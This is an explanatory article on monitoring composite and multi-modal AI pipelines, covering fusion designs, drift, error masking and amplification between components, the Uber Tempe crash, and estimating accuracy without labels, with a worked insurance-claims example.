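# Monitoring composite and multi-modal AI pipelines

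## Pipelines with several models and the points where they can be watched

A composite pipeline is a system in which several models or ordinary programs pass data to one another to produce one result. Each model or program is a component with its own input and output. Monitoring means measuring such a system while people are using it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), uses the word for any measurement taken once a system is at least partly in operation.

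Much of the research literature calls a composite pipeline a "compound AI system". *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes one as models and conventional software under explicit control logic, which determines which component handles each input, what context it receives and how intermediate results are combined. The survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) uses a stricter definition that requires a large language model. Composite pipelines also include systems without one, such as many self-driving car systems.

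### Components and the data between them

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, put the idea in mathematical form. The system is a directed graph, meaning a set of nodes with arrows between them. Node i holds an operation fᵢ, which turns an input Xᵢ into an output:

Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ)

Θᵢ stands for the component's settings, such as the weights of a neural network or the wording of a prompt. An arrow from i to j means that Yᵢ becomes part of Xⱼ, and a component with several incoming arrows receives the outputs joined together. Arrows can be conditional, so two items can take different routes through the same system. For example, a pipeline might call a calculator only for questions that contain numbers. Each component runs at most once per item unless the graph has loops, which allow repeated searches or several rounds of debate between models.

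A component is upstream of the components that use its output, which are downstream of it. An intermediate representation is anything produced between the first input and the final output, such as scores, retrieved documents, plans or a model's internal activations. One common kind is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image, a text or another item.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a three-component system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector turns the image into a list of words with recognition scores, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, which has no access to the image, uses the list to generate the 500 most likely captions, each with a score. A reranker then compares these captions with the image and picks one. A person can understand all the data passed between the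 components, which is a large part of why the system is practical to inspect.

### Three types in use

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes classical self-driving software as a chain of four stages. A perception module turns sensor readings into boxes around nearby road users, with positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where those road users will go over the next several seconds, a planning module generates a path for the car, and a control layer converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. The newer end-to-end approach trains these modules jointly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixture of the two. One encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, a vision-language model handles rare scenes from camera data, and a decoder generates trajectories from the output of both. A separate onboard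 layer then checks the trajectories. Waymo says it keeps explicit objects alongside the embeddings partly so that it can validate safety during driving.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a shorter chain in which a search component finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that the two components need separate measurement because a poor answer may come from missing documents, irrelevant documents, or bad writing based on good documents, and the answer alone does not show which.

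The third type comes from medical image reading. *MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026) describes a research prototype for chest X-rays. A classifier gives a probability for each of 14 findings, a second step names the region of the chest behind each positive one, and a language model writes the report. The language model receives only the labels, probabilities and regions, so anyone can check the findings in the report against the classifier's numbers. The web-hosted version replaces this chain with a single vision-language model. One of its reports stated a cardiothoracic ratio (the width of the heart relative to the chest) that nothing in the system had measured, and the system had no intermediate list of findings from an independent classifier to check it against.

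### The claims pipeline

A car insurer's claims pipeline, invented for illustration, has four components.

| Component | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Image model | Photos of the damaged car | A damage score from 0 to 100 |
| Text reader (OCR, optical character recognition) | A scan of the claim form | Fields such as the date, the damaged part and the repair cost claimed, each with a confidence value |
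| Fusion step | The damage score and the form fields | A recommendation: pay a stated sum, refuse, or refer to a person |
| Language model | The recommendation and the form fields | The decision letter |

The text reader sends its output to both the fusion step and the language model, which needs the customer's name and the date of the accident to write the letter. A misread date can therefore appear in the letter without affecting the recommended sum.

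### Early, intermediate and late fusion

A modality is a kind of input, such as image, text, sound, radar or LiDAR (distance measured by laser), and fusion combines information from several modalities into one result. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models for cancer data, describes the three usual types of fusion. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed inputs before they reach the main model. In intermediate fusion, each modality passes through its own encoder, a network that produces an embedding, and the system then joins the embeddings. Late fusion combines complete predictions from each modality by voting, averaging or using a further trained model.

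*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) used Swedish patient records to build models with early, late and intermediate fusion. For early fusion, the researchers averaged laboratory and medication values over time, combined them with the patient's fixed data in one table and trained a classifier on it. They had to leave out free text. For late fusion, they took a weighted average of the separate classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to classifiers that had done better in validation. For intermediate fusion, they removed the separate classifiers' output layers and joined what remained. This removed each modality's own prediction, which would have been useful to compare when monitoring the pipeline.

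*What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) writes one design as a classifier h applied to joined embeddings, h([z_img; z_text]), and another as a classifier applied to joined probabilities, h([p_img; p_text]). In the second design, p_img and p_text are separate predictions for the same question, so a program can test whether they point to the same class. The first design doesn't allow this check because it produces only one answer, and its two embeddings have no common scale of right and wrong.

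Papers use the names for types of fusion inconsistently. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* calls joining embeddings "early fusion", which others would call intermediate, and uses "mid" fusion for joining the scores of separate classifiers. The usage differs again in work on multi-modal language models, where An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, use "late fusion" for encoders attached to a language model, an arrangement that produces no separate decision for each modality. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether each modality produces its own output before the data are combined.

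*A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) combines independent detections from cameras, LiDARs and radars, so each kind of sensor produces its own list of surrounding vehicles. *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), on ordinary driving, goes further by matching detections from the different sensors object by object and checking each matched object for conflicts before merging the detections.

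The claims pipeline uses late fusion, but the photos yield a damage score and the form yields a sum of money, so the insurer needs a conversion, such as a table of typical repair bills for each score. If a score of 10 usually goes with a bill of about €400, a claim for €6,000 with that score is a conflict. A test like this, of whether conclusions from different modalities are compatible, is called a cross-modal consistency check. The disagreement rate is the share of claims on which the check finds a conflict. If the insurer had fed the photos and form together into one model, there would be no damage score to compare with the form.

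### Four observation points

The insurer can take measurements at four places.

1. Each component. Does the image model, or the text reader, still do its own job as well as it used to?
2. The final output. Is the decision that reaches the customer correct?
3. The data between components. Do the scores, fields and recommendations still resemble those of a period when the pipeline worked well?
4. The agreement between modalities. Do the photos and the form support compatible conclusions about the same claim?

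Monitoring at the first point is called component-level monitoring, and monitoring at the second is called end-to-end or aggregate monitoring. In practice, few teams seem to cover everything. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources on monitoring in production and divided systems into five layers, which range from data preparation to business results and include the computing infrastructure. No source covered all five layers, and only eight covered four. Most attention went to the layer where the model runs.

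Results at the four points can contradict one another, because components can hide, pass on or create errors. Masking occurs when one component hides another's errors, so that the final output changes little. For example, the fusion step might give the damage score so little weight that a failing image model hardly alters the payments. A boundary failure occurs when components pass their own checks but one component's output no longer suits the next. If an updated text reader started writing sums in cents, the sums would still be accurate, but every claim would be multiplied by a hundred. A common-cause failure affects several components or sensors at once. If the insurer's phone app starts blurring every upload, both the image model and the text reader receive worse input, and they may even agree on a wrong answer.

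### Correct answers, baselines and drift

Checking whether a decision was wrong requires its ground truth, meaning the correct answer for that item. For a damage score, that might be the garage's final bill, which arrives weeks after the decision and may never arrive if the insurer refused the claim. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes both problems in card payments and lending. Confirming that a card payment was fraudulent takes weeks, and a lender learns only whether the applicants it accepted repay. An error rate calculated from accepted cases alone can be biased, because the model's decisions determined which cases were included.

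While waiting, a team can compare current measurements with a baseline, the values measured in a period of normal operation. A departure from the baseline may be a sign of drift, a change over time in the data or in the relation between data and correct answers. After a hailstorm, the insurer receives many more photos of dented roofs, so the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, although any given dent costs the same to repair as before. This is input drift, which some authors call virtual drift or covariate shift. If the price of spare parts jumps, the photos look the same but the correct answers are higher, so the distribution of correct answers for a given input, P(Y given X), has changed. The usual name for this is concept drift, or real drift.

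Comparing today's photos with last year's can reveal the hailstorm but not the price rise, which doesn't change the photos. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general limit: without correct answers, a detector can find input drift, alone or mixed with a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers (concept drift), but never concept drift alone. Yet only two of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues report monitoring concept drift.

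*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a classifier's precision (the share of its positive results that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without correct answers gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate access to the answers raised the alarm soon after the decline began. When the answers arrived a week late, the alarm came several simulation steps later, with each step representing about 1.7 days. When the delay was months to years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, no alarm came before the simulation ended.

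### Precision, recall and alarms

Precision and recall are common measures for components that pick items out. Precision is the share of flagged items that the component flagged correctly. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of the items it should have flagged that it did flag. Nushi and colleagues applied both to the visual detector in the captioning system, using word lists corrected by crowdworkers as ground truth. Precision was the share of detected words that were in the corrected list, and recall was the share of words in that list that the detector found.

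Suppose the insurer's image model flags severe damage, and 200 of 1,000 claims in one month are severe. The model flags 180 of them and 80 of the other 800, so its recall is 180/200, or 90%, and its precision is 180/260, about 69%. The next month, only 100 of 1,000 claims are severe. The model performs as well as before, flagging 90 of those and 90 of the other 900. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to 50%. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor both recall and specificity, the share of harmless items that a model correctly does not flag (90% in both months here). Neither changes just because severe claims become rarer, provided that severe and non-severe claims each look as they did before.

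Overall accuracy can be misleading when a finding is rare. At the default threshold, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy's classifier never reported 11 of its 14 findings in 12,000 test images, so its recall for those findings was zero. One of them was an enlarged heart, present in 2.7% of the images. The classifier was therefore more than 97% accurate on that finding without ever reporting it. Its scores ranked images with enlarged hearts well above the others, so the fault lay in turning scores into decisions. A monitor that recorded only accuracy would have missed this fault.

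Monitors make the same two kinds of error as the models they monitor, false alarms and missed faults. They can therefore also be evaluated by precision, the share of alarms that were justified, and recall, the share of faults that raised an alarm. Running more tests produces more false alarms. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the monitor compared 22 input features at every step, and some crossed the alarm threshold by chance before any drift had begun.

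After a justified alarm, staff still have to find out which component is at fault. This is called fault identification, while fault detection only establishes that something is wrong. If complaints about the insurer's decision letters double in a week, the insurer has detected a fault, but the cause could be any of the four components or the data passing between two of them. Staff might then check a sample of forms by hand and find that the text reader has started to drop the last digit of the repair cost. That would identify one faulty component, though it would not rule out a second.

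## How errors are hidden, amplified and created between components

### Masking in numbers

In the claims pipeline, the fusion step can mask some of the text reader's errors. Suppose the text reader misses the decimal point in a repair cost of €400.00 and passes on €40,000. The damage score is only 10, so the fusion step can recognise the sum as implausible and restore the decimal point. If the text reader is right on a share a of claims, and the fusion step repairs a share r of its errors and adds none of its own, the accuracy of the whole system is

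S = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

Let r be 0.8. When the text reader's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the system's accuracy falls only from 99% to 97%. Both error rates triple, but the increase is much harder to notice in the system's final decisions. In a sample of 200 checked claims, the text reader's errors would rise from about 10 to 30, while wrong decisions would rise from about 2 to 6, an increase an auditor could easily put down to chance.

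The fusion step needs a good damage score to make these repairs. If the phone app then starts blurring photos and r drops to 0.2, system accuracy falls to 88%. If the text reader were working properly, the same drop in r would lower accuracy only to 96%. A masked fault leaves the system less able to tolerate another, but customers barely notice until something else breaks.

In real systems, r varies with the kind of error and with the downstream model. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested systems that answer questions from 8,561 scanned pages, after damaging the OCR text with either misread content or stray formatting. Under severe damage, roughly two thirds of the questions had altered evidence, yet about half of the correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model came from these questions. A 72-billion-parameter model answered more of the affected questions correctly.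 Measured as a share of all questions, the gain was 9.4 percentage points for formatting damage but only 3.5 for misread content. A system switched from the large model to the smaller one would therefore tolerate fewer OCR errors, even if the OCR stayed the same. These figures give only a rough indication of r, because some of the altered text may not have mattered to the answer.

Even the best OCR model that Zhang and colleagues tested lowered the quality of the final answers by 14% compared with human-corrected text. The usual OCR measure, edit distance (how many changes would turn the output into the correct text), predicted such losses poorly. The tool MinerU had a better edit distance than Marker, 0.24 against 0.28, but the search component found more of the evidence in Marker's text, and the final answers were almost equally good with either tool.

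### Repairing one component at a time

Nushi and colleagues measured how much correcting one component's output affects a system's final output. They ran their three-component captioning system on 1,000 photographs, and crowdworkers rated the captions. Workers then corrected one component's output, and the researchers ran the remaining components on the corrected version and collected new ratings.

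Workers corrected the detector's output by adding missing words and removing wrong ones. They corrected the language model's output by striking out captions that were ungrammatical or described implausible situations, and the reranker's by choosing the best of its top ten captions.

| Repaired output | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector, all words | 68.0% |
| Visual detector, object words only | 69.1% |
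| Visual detector, activity words only | 57.1% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. The reranker comes last, so no later component can undo its repair. However, it can only choose among the captions it receives, and for about a fifth of the images, none of its top ten captions was satisfactory.

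Correcting the activity words brought no gain. The fall from 57.8% to 57.1% amounts to seven captions in a thousand, too few to establish harm, but some individual captions clearly got worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model, which gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, produced a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues use the term non-monotonic error for cases like this, where a better output from one component can lead to a worse output from the system.

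They also describe entanglement, in which the effect of one component depends so much on the others that nobody can divide the blame between them. In one case, the final caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture, a mistake that any of three components could have prevented. The detector listed the word with a middling score of 0.57, the language model built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score.

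The gains from repairing each of the three components separately add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing them all together. On average, then, the repairs worked almost independently, though the average can hide opposite effects in individual images. No engineering team can make the perfect repairs the method assumes, so the table gives upper limits on the gain from improving each component while the others stay unchanged.

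### Entanglement and learned compensation

Two years before the captioning study, Sculley, Holt and colleagues described entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), drawing on their experience at Google. If the distribution of one input to a model changes, retraining may alter the weight of every other input, which they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper offers no measurements, but it describes several mechanisms that later researchers tested.

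Correcting one component can create an error if a later component has learned to compensate for the original fault. Suppose an insurer's text reader has always read repair costs 10% too low, and the fusion step, trained on those readings, has learned to divide them by 0.9. The supplier then corrects the text reader, and its score improves on every test. But the fusion step still divides by 0.9, so the insurer now pays about 11% too much on every claim.

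Teams sometimes build such compensation on purpose, by training a small model to correct an existing model's output for a slightly different task. Sculley and colleagues call a stack of these models a correction cascade, which can end in an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate harms the system. One precaution they describe is to keep serving a frozen copy of the old output until the team has checked the new version with the models that use it.

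### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining the fusion step on the corrected readings would remove the 11% overpayment. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether an upstream improvement can do harm even after such retraining. In what they call a self-defeating improvement, a team replaces a model with one that has a lower loss (a measure of error on a fixed test set) and retrains all the downstream models on the new output, but at least one of them still performs worse than before.

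To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L be its expected loss, and L* the lowest loss that any system could reach on the task. Two values lie between them. L₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach with the upstream output it receives. L₂ is the lowest loss that the chosen type of downstream model could reach with that output. Then

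L − L* = (L₁ − L*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂)

The term L₁ − L* is the upstream error, caused by upstream output that is unsuited to the task. A model that separates cats from dogs might improve by giving all dogs nearly the same embedding, which would leave a downstream model with little information for telling breeds apart.

L₂ − L₁ is the approximation error, which arises when the upstream output contains the necessary information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. A linear classifier, for example, can only separate two classes with a straight boundary. If more accurate upstream positions place the classes so that only a curve separates them, the classifier becomes less accurate.

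L − L₂ is the estimation error, which arises because training did not find the best model of the chosen type, often because there was too little data. In an example by Wu and colleagues, better upstream positions require a more complicated boundary, and six training examples are too few to find it.

With two upstream models, part of the upstream error, which Wu and colleagues call the compatibility error, depends on how well the models suit each other. Two models may make opposite mistakes that a downstream model has learned to cancel out, so correcting only one of them leaves the other's mistakes in the output. The two may also become too similar. If the insurer ran two different image models and replaced the weaker one with a copy of the stronger, the average quality of the scores would rise, but the fusion step would receive the same score twice. Sculley and colleagues warned of the same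 effect in groups of models that vote.

### A better depth estimate and worse car detection

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a realistic system, using KITTI, a public dataset for research on self-driving cars. The first model compares the left and right images from a stereo camera to estimate disparity, the horizontal shift of each point between the two images. A fixed formula, depth = C/disparity, where C is a constant of the camera, then converts disparity to depth, which gives a 3D point cloud. Separate models use the images and the point cloud to detect cars and pedestrians.

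With this formula, the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant points than for near ones. If C = 400, with disparity in pixels and depth in metres, a point with a disparity of 40 is 10 metres away, and an error of one pixel moves it by about 25 centimetres. A point with a disparity of 8 is 50 metres away, and the same error moves it by 6 or 7 metres. Training a model to reduce depth errors therefore puts most of the weight on distant points, while training it to reduce disparity errors puts more weight on near ones.

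When Wu and colleagues replaced a model of the first kind with one of the second, the disparity loss improved from 1.28 to 1.21. They retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each disparity model's output. The table gives average precision for 3D detection, a score out of 100 that summarises precision across recall levels.

| Detector and training | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
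|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby pedestrians only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Car detection fell with both detectors, though only by about one point, and the results come without margins of error. The new model was better within 20 metres but worse beyond, and most cars in the recordings are fairly far away. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to this upstream error, which is a plausible explanation.

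Point-RCNN's score for pedestrians fell by almost seven points. Frustum PointNet's was unchanged in three dimensions but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when scored on a view from above. These losses occurred even though the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better. The detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose 3D points had become noisier. When the researchers trained them on nearby pedestrians only, the new disparity model gave better results with both detectors. The original training had therefore failed to use information that was available, which is an approximation or estimation error.

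The narrower training helped the two detectors unequally. Frustum PointNet ended at 46.14, above every earlier 3D result. Point-RCNN reached 34.20, which only returned it to about its level before the disparity model was improved.

Monitoring the average disparity loss would have missed the deterioration beyond 20 metres, because the average improved throughout. A team that tracked the loss by distance would have seen the deterioration, but only if it knew that the car detector depended on that range.

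### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's perception component tracked each object and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction component used the class and the object's earlier positions to forecast its path. Whenever the class changed, the prediction component discarded the earlier positions.

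The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
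| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Several seconds of position data could have shown that she was crossing the road. But each time the system changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions. When a classification lasted long enough for a forecast, the system predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

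The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its classifications were wrong, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The changing classifications might have done less harm if the prediction component had kept the earlier positions, and Uber later changed the software to keep them. The NTSB, however, gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also named Uber's poor safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

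### Information lost between language models

Language-model pipelines can lose essential information in a similar way if each component receives only the text from the one before it. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss without inserting any errors. They split the solving of mathematics problems into stages and ran each pipeline twice with the same model and instructions, giving the original problem to only the first stage in one run and to every stage in the other.

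The largest loss in the main comparison came from gemma-3-12B in a four-stage pipeline. It solved 55.5% of the problems when every stage saw the original problem and 15.0% when only the first stage did. The same model solved 79.5% in a single call with no pipeline. Three models also received a version of the original problem with nearly all its words blanked out. This recovered none of the loss, so the benefit of seeing the original came from its content, not from the longer input.

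Much of the loss depended on the wording of one instruction. In a three-stage pipeline, gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 points when an early stage was instructed to list the quantities in the problem, but 7.0 points when that stage was also instructed to list "every relationship stated between them". An equivalent fault could occur in the claims pipeline if a customer claims €900 for each of two doors and the text reader passes on "repair cost: €900" and "doors: 2". Both fields are accurate, but without the words "for each", the insurer pays half of what it owes.

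The location of a repair also mattered. Bu and colleagues used a pipeline that lost information at one known point, and showed the original problem again to a single stage. All seven models did better when the stage after the loss saw the problem again than when the stage before it did. On one of the two problem sets, all seven did slightly worse with the repair at the earlier stage than with no repair. The study used fairly small models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on problems where one missing relationship can ruin the answer, so the size of the losses may not carry over to other tasks.

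Mismatched conventions between components can cause errors even when no information is missing. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) describes a pipeline for designing optical chips that used different language models for different stages. The step that extracts the required parts from a request improved, but the next step, which selects components, did worse than in any version that used one model throughout, and the share of successful designs did not rise. The models named parts and parameters differently, which led to wrong choices, often without an error message.

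*Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) presents a method that chooses the best model for one component at a time, based on the finding that in many systems the final result improves whenever a component does. A team can reasonably expect an upgrade to help, but it has to measure the whole system to confirm that.

### How far errors spread

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, studied a chain of four language models that extracts numbers from company filings, calculates changes, writes a report and reviews it. They altered 346 figures after the first step and followed the errors through the rest of the chain. In one illustration, a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion, the second model calculates an 8.3% increase from it, and the third writes about rising cost pressure. The reviewer, which has no access to the filings, approves the text because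 it is consistent.

GPT-4o, judging without access to the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures after the first step and 50.9% after the last. A program that compared the numbers with the correct ones found 91.9% and then 67.1%. Part of this decline may be harmless, since a figure that the writer leaves out can no longer be found or mislead anyone. In a separate run with another model and no checks, only 60.7% of the false figures remained at the end.

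Checking after every step and passing corrections to the next model reduced that share to 16.2%, while a single check at the end left it at 58.4%. However, the final check could only report errors, because no later step could correct them. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of when a check happens with the effect of being able to act on it.

The damage from an error also depends on how many components receive it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into six arrangements of cooperating language models, including chains, votes and debates. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error reached only one model, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input they all shared. Masking an error requires at least one component with better information, and a common-cause failure such as this shared error leaves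 none.

To predict such effects, Yu and colleagues ran the same questions with and without an error and measured how much the error changed the text entering and leaving each model. They then fitted a matrix M for each model, so that x_out = M x_in, where x lists the sizes of the changes for several kinds of error. With only one kind of error, M is a single factor, which weakens the error if it is below 1 and amplifies it if it is above 1. The factors multiply along a chain, so two models with factors 0.5 and 1.6 pass on 80% of the original change. Predictions made this way had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression directly from the inserted error to the final output.

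Published figures for amplification are easy to misread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single language-model agents with teams of them in 260 configurations. Teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent. A second factor, of about 4 to 17, estimates the extra work caused by poor coordination, not the increase in wrong answers. A 17-fold increase in wrong answers would often be impossible, since a single agent already failed 65% of the finance tasks, for example. Averages also hide large differences between tasks. A team with a coordinator failed only 37% of those finance tasks. On a planning task in Minecraft, a team whose members did not communicate failed 83% of the time, compared with 43% for a single agent.

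When an upstream error is followed by a downstream error, the first may not have caused the second, because a difficult item can cause both components to fail independently. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own estimates. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing results on the same question with and without an inserted error, but records from normal operation rarely allow such a comparison.

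*CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, analyzes errors in the steps used to build it. In one part of the process, the downstream error rate was 31.41% after clean upstream output and 47.45% after imperfect output. But items with upstream faults contributed at most 15.73% of the downstream errors. Even if those faults caused the entire difference between the two rates, they would account for only about 5% of all downstream errors, so most of the errors began downstream.

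*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) reports the opposite pattern in pipelines where the first model writes a plan for the others. The vast majority of failures that later models could not repair began with a faulty plan. GPT-4o, the weakest planner on one question set, introduced an error in 11% of cases on that set and 40% on the hardest set. The plan shapes all the later work, so a mistake in it leaves the other models with little correct information to repair it with.

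## Monitoring each component separately

### Speed, errors and valid input

The easiest component-level measurements to collect don't require knowing the correct answers. A monitor can record how long a component takes per item, how often it crashes or times out, and whether it is running. It can raise an alarm within minutes if the insurer's text reader stops responding, but it can't detect when the text reader responds promptly with the wrong date.

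Validity checks test the input before the component uses it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) groups common data faults into missing values, out-of-date values and values that the pipeline has started to compute differently. In the claims pipeline, the repair cost might be blank, the table of typical repair bills might be a year old, or an update might have swapped day and month in every date. Blank fields are easy to count, and a time stamp shows when a table is old. A changed computation is harder to find because each value can look normal, so Leest and colleagues compare what the same source values produced before and after the change.

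Fixed rules, such as a ban on negative prices, catch obvious faults. But accuracy can fall without any input breaking a rule, as Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) point out in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*. Drift tests on every input feature, by contrast, raise many false alarms, partly because even trivial changes become statistically significant on large datasets. Teams still use drift as a stand-in for performance because correct answers are often missing, according to Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies. Leest and colleagues cite evidence that drift correlates only weakly with losses in performance.

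### Confidence and labelled samples

Many models attach a confidence value to each output. The values are calibrated if they match the share of correct outputs, so that about 90% of the fields read with confidence 0.9 are right. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses a common measure of the mismatch, the expected calibration error. It sorts n items into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin Bⱼ with the accuracy there:

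ECE = Σⱼ (|Bⱼ|/n) · |conf(Bⱼ) − acc(Bⱼ)|

Suppose the text reader reads 800 fields with an average confidence of 0.98 and gets 96% of them right, and reads another 200 with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 60% right. With these two bins, the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. A drop in average confidence is a useful warning, but steady confidence is only weak evidence that the reader is still accurate. If a scanner loses decimal points, for example, the remaining digits may be sharp, and the text reader will misread the amount with high confidence.

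Checking a random sample by hand avoids this problem. If a clerk compares 200 forms with the text reader's output and finds 190 correct, the estimated accuracy is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A fall to 93% would be easy to miss, and halving the margin would take 800 forms. Still, a clerk can check the text reader's output immediately, while the correct payment may depend on a garage bill that arrives weeks later. Checking the image model that early would require the insurer to pay an assessor to score photos.

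### Estimating accuracy without labels

When labels are late or expensive, a team can estimate accuracy from the confidence values. The simplest estimate is their average, which equals the expected accuracy if the values are calibrated. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that this method beat more complex ones in many tests on synthetic data, though the ranking depended heavily on the case. The estimate is unreliable if the values are poorly calibrated, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that values calibrated on one period's labelled data may not stay calibrated once the data drift.

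Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that depends less on the exact values, called average thresholded confidence. For the insurer's text reader, it would work like this:

1. Take labelled data from a normal period, for example 1,000 repair costs, of which the text reader got 950 right.
2. Find the confidence threshold that 950 of the 1,000 readings exceed. Suppose it is 0.71.
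3. Apply the same threshold to new, unlabelled data. This week, 4,500 of 5,000 readings exceed 0.71.
4. Report that share, 90%, as the estimated accuracy.

Some readings below the threshold are right, and some above it are wrong. Of the 50 old readings below it, perhaps 30 were wrong and 20 right, which means another 20 wrong readings lay above it. The accuracy estimate is correct as long as the number of right readings below the threshold equals the number of wrong ones above it. If a new scanner produces sharp but false digits, more wrong readings land above the threshold and the estimate is too high.

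On most of the image and text datasets that Garg and colleagues tested, the estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. They were much worse when the new data contained subgroups missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known class. In those cases, the best version was off by about 7 to 18 points, and average confidence by about 22 to 30. An insurer could have the same problem when a new type of car goes on sale.

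*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of estimating performance on 197 changes in image data, using classifiers trained on classes of very unequal size. Average thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by 4.38 points, or 3.50 with a separate threshold for each predicted class. In a test with only the two rarest classes, the error was 27.0 points, and class-specific thresholds reduced it only to 21.7. Accuracy was also one of the easier measures to estimate. Even with class-specific settings, the average error was about 27 points for precision and 14 for the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Li and colleagues recommend checking a small labelled sample after a severe change. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) builds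 labelling into the monitor, which requests labels only when the uncertainty of its estimate passes a threshold.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can determine a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data without assumptions about how inputs relate to correct answers. An estimate based on the image model's confidence would therefore miss a rise in the price of spare parts, as would a drift test on the photos.

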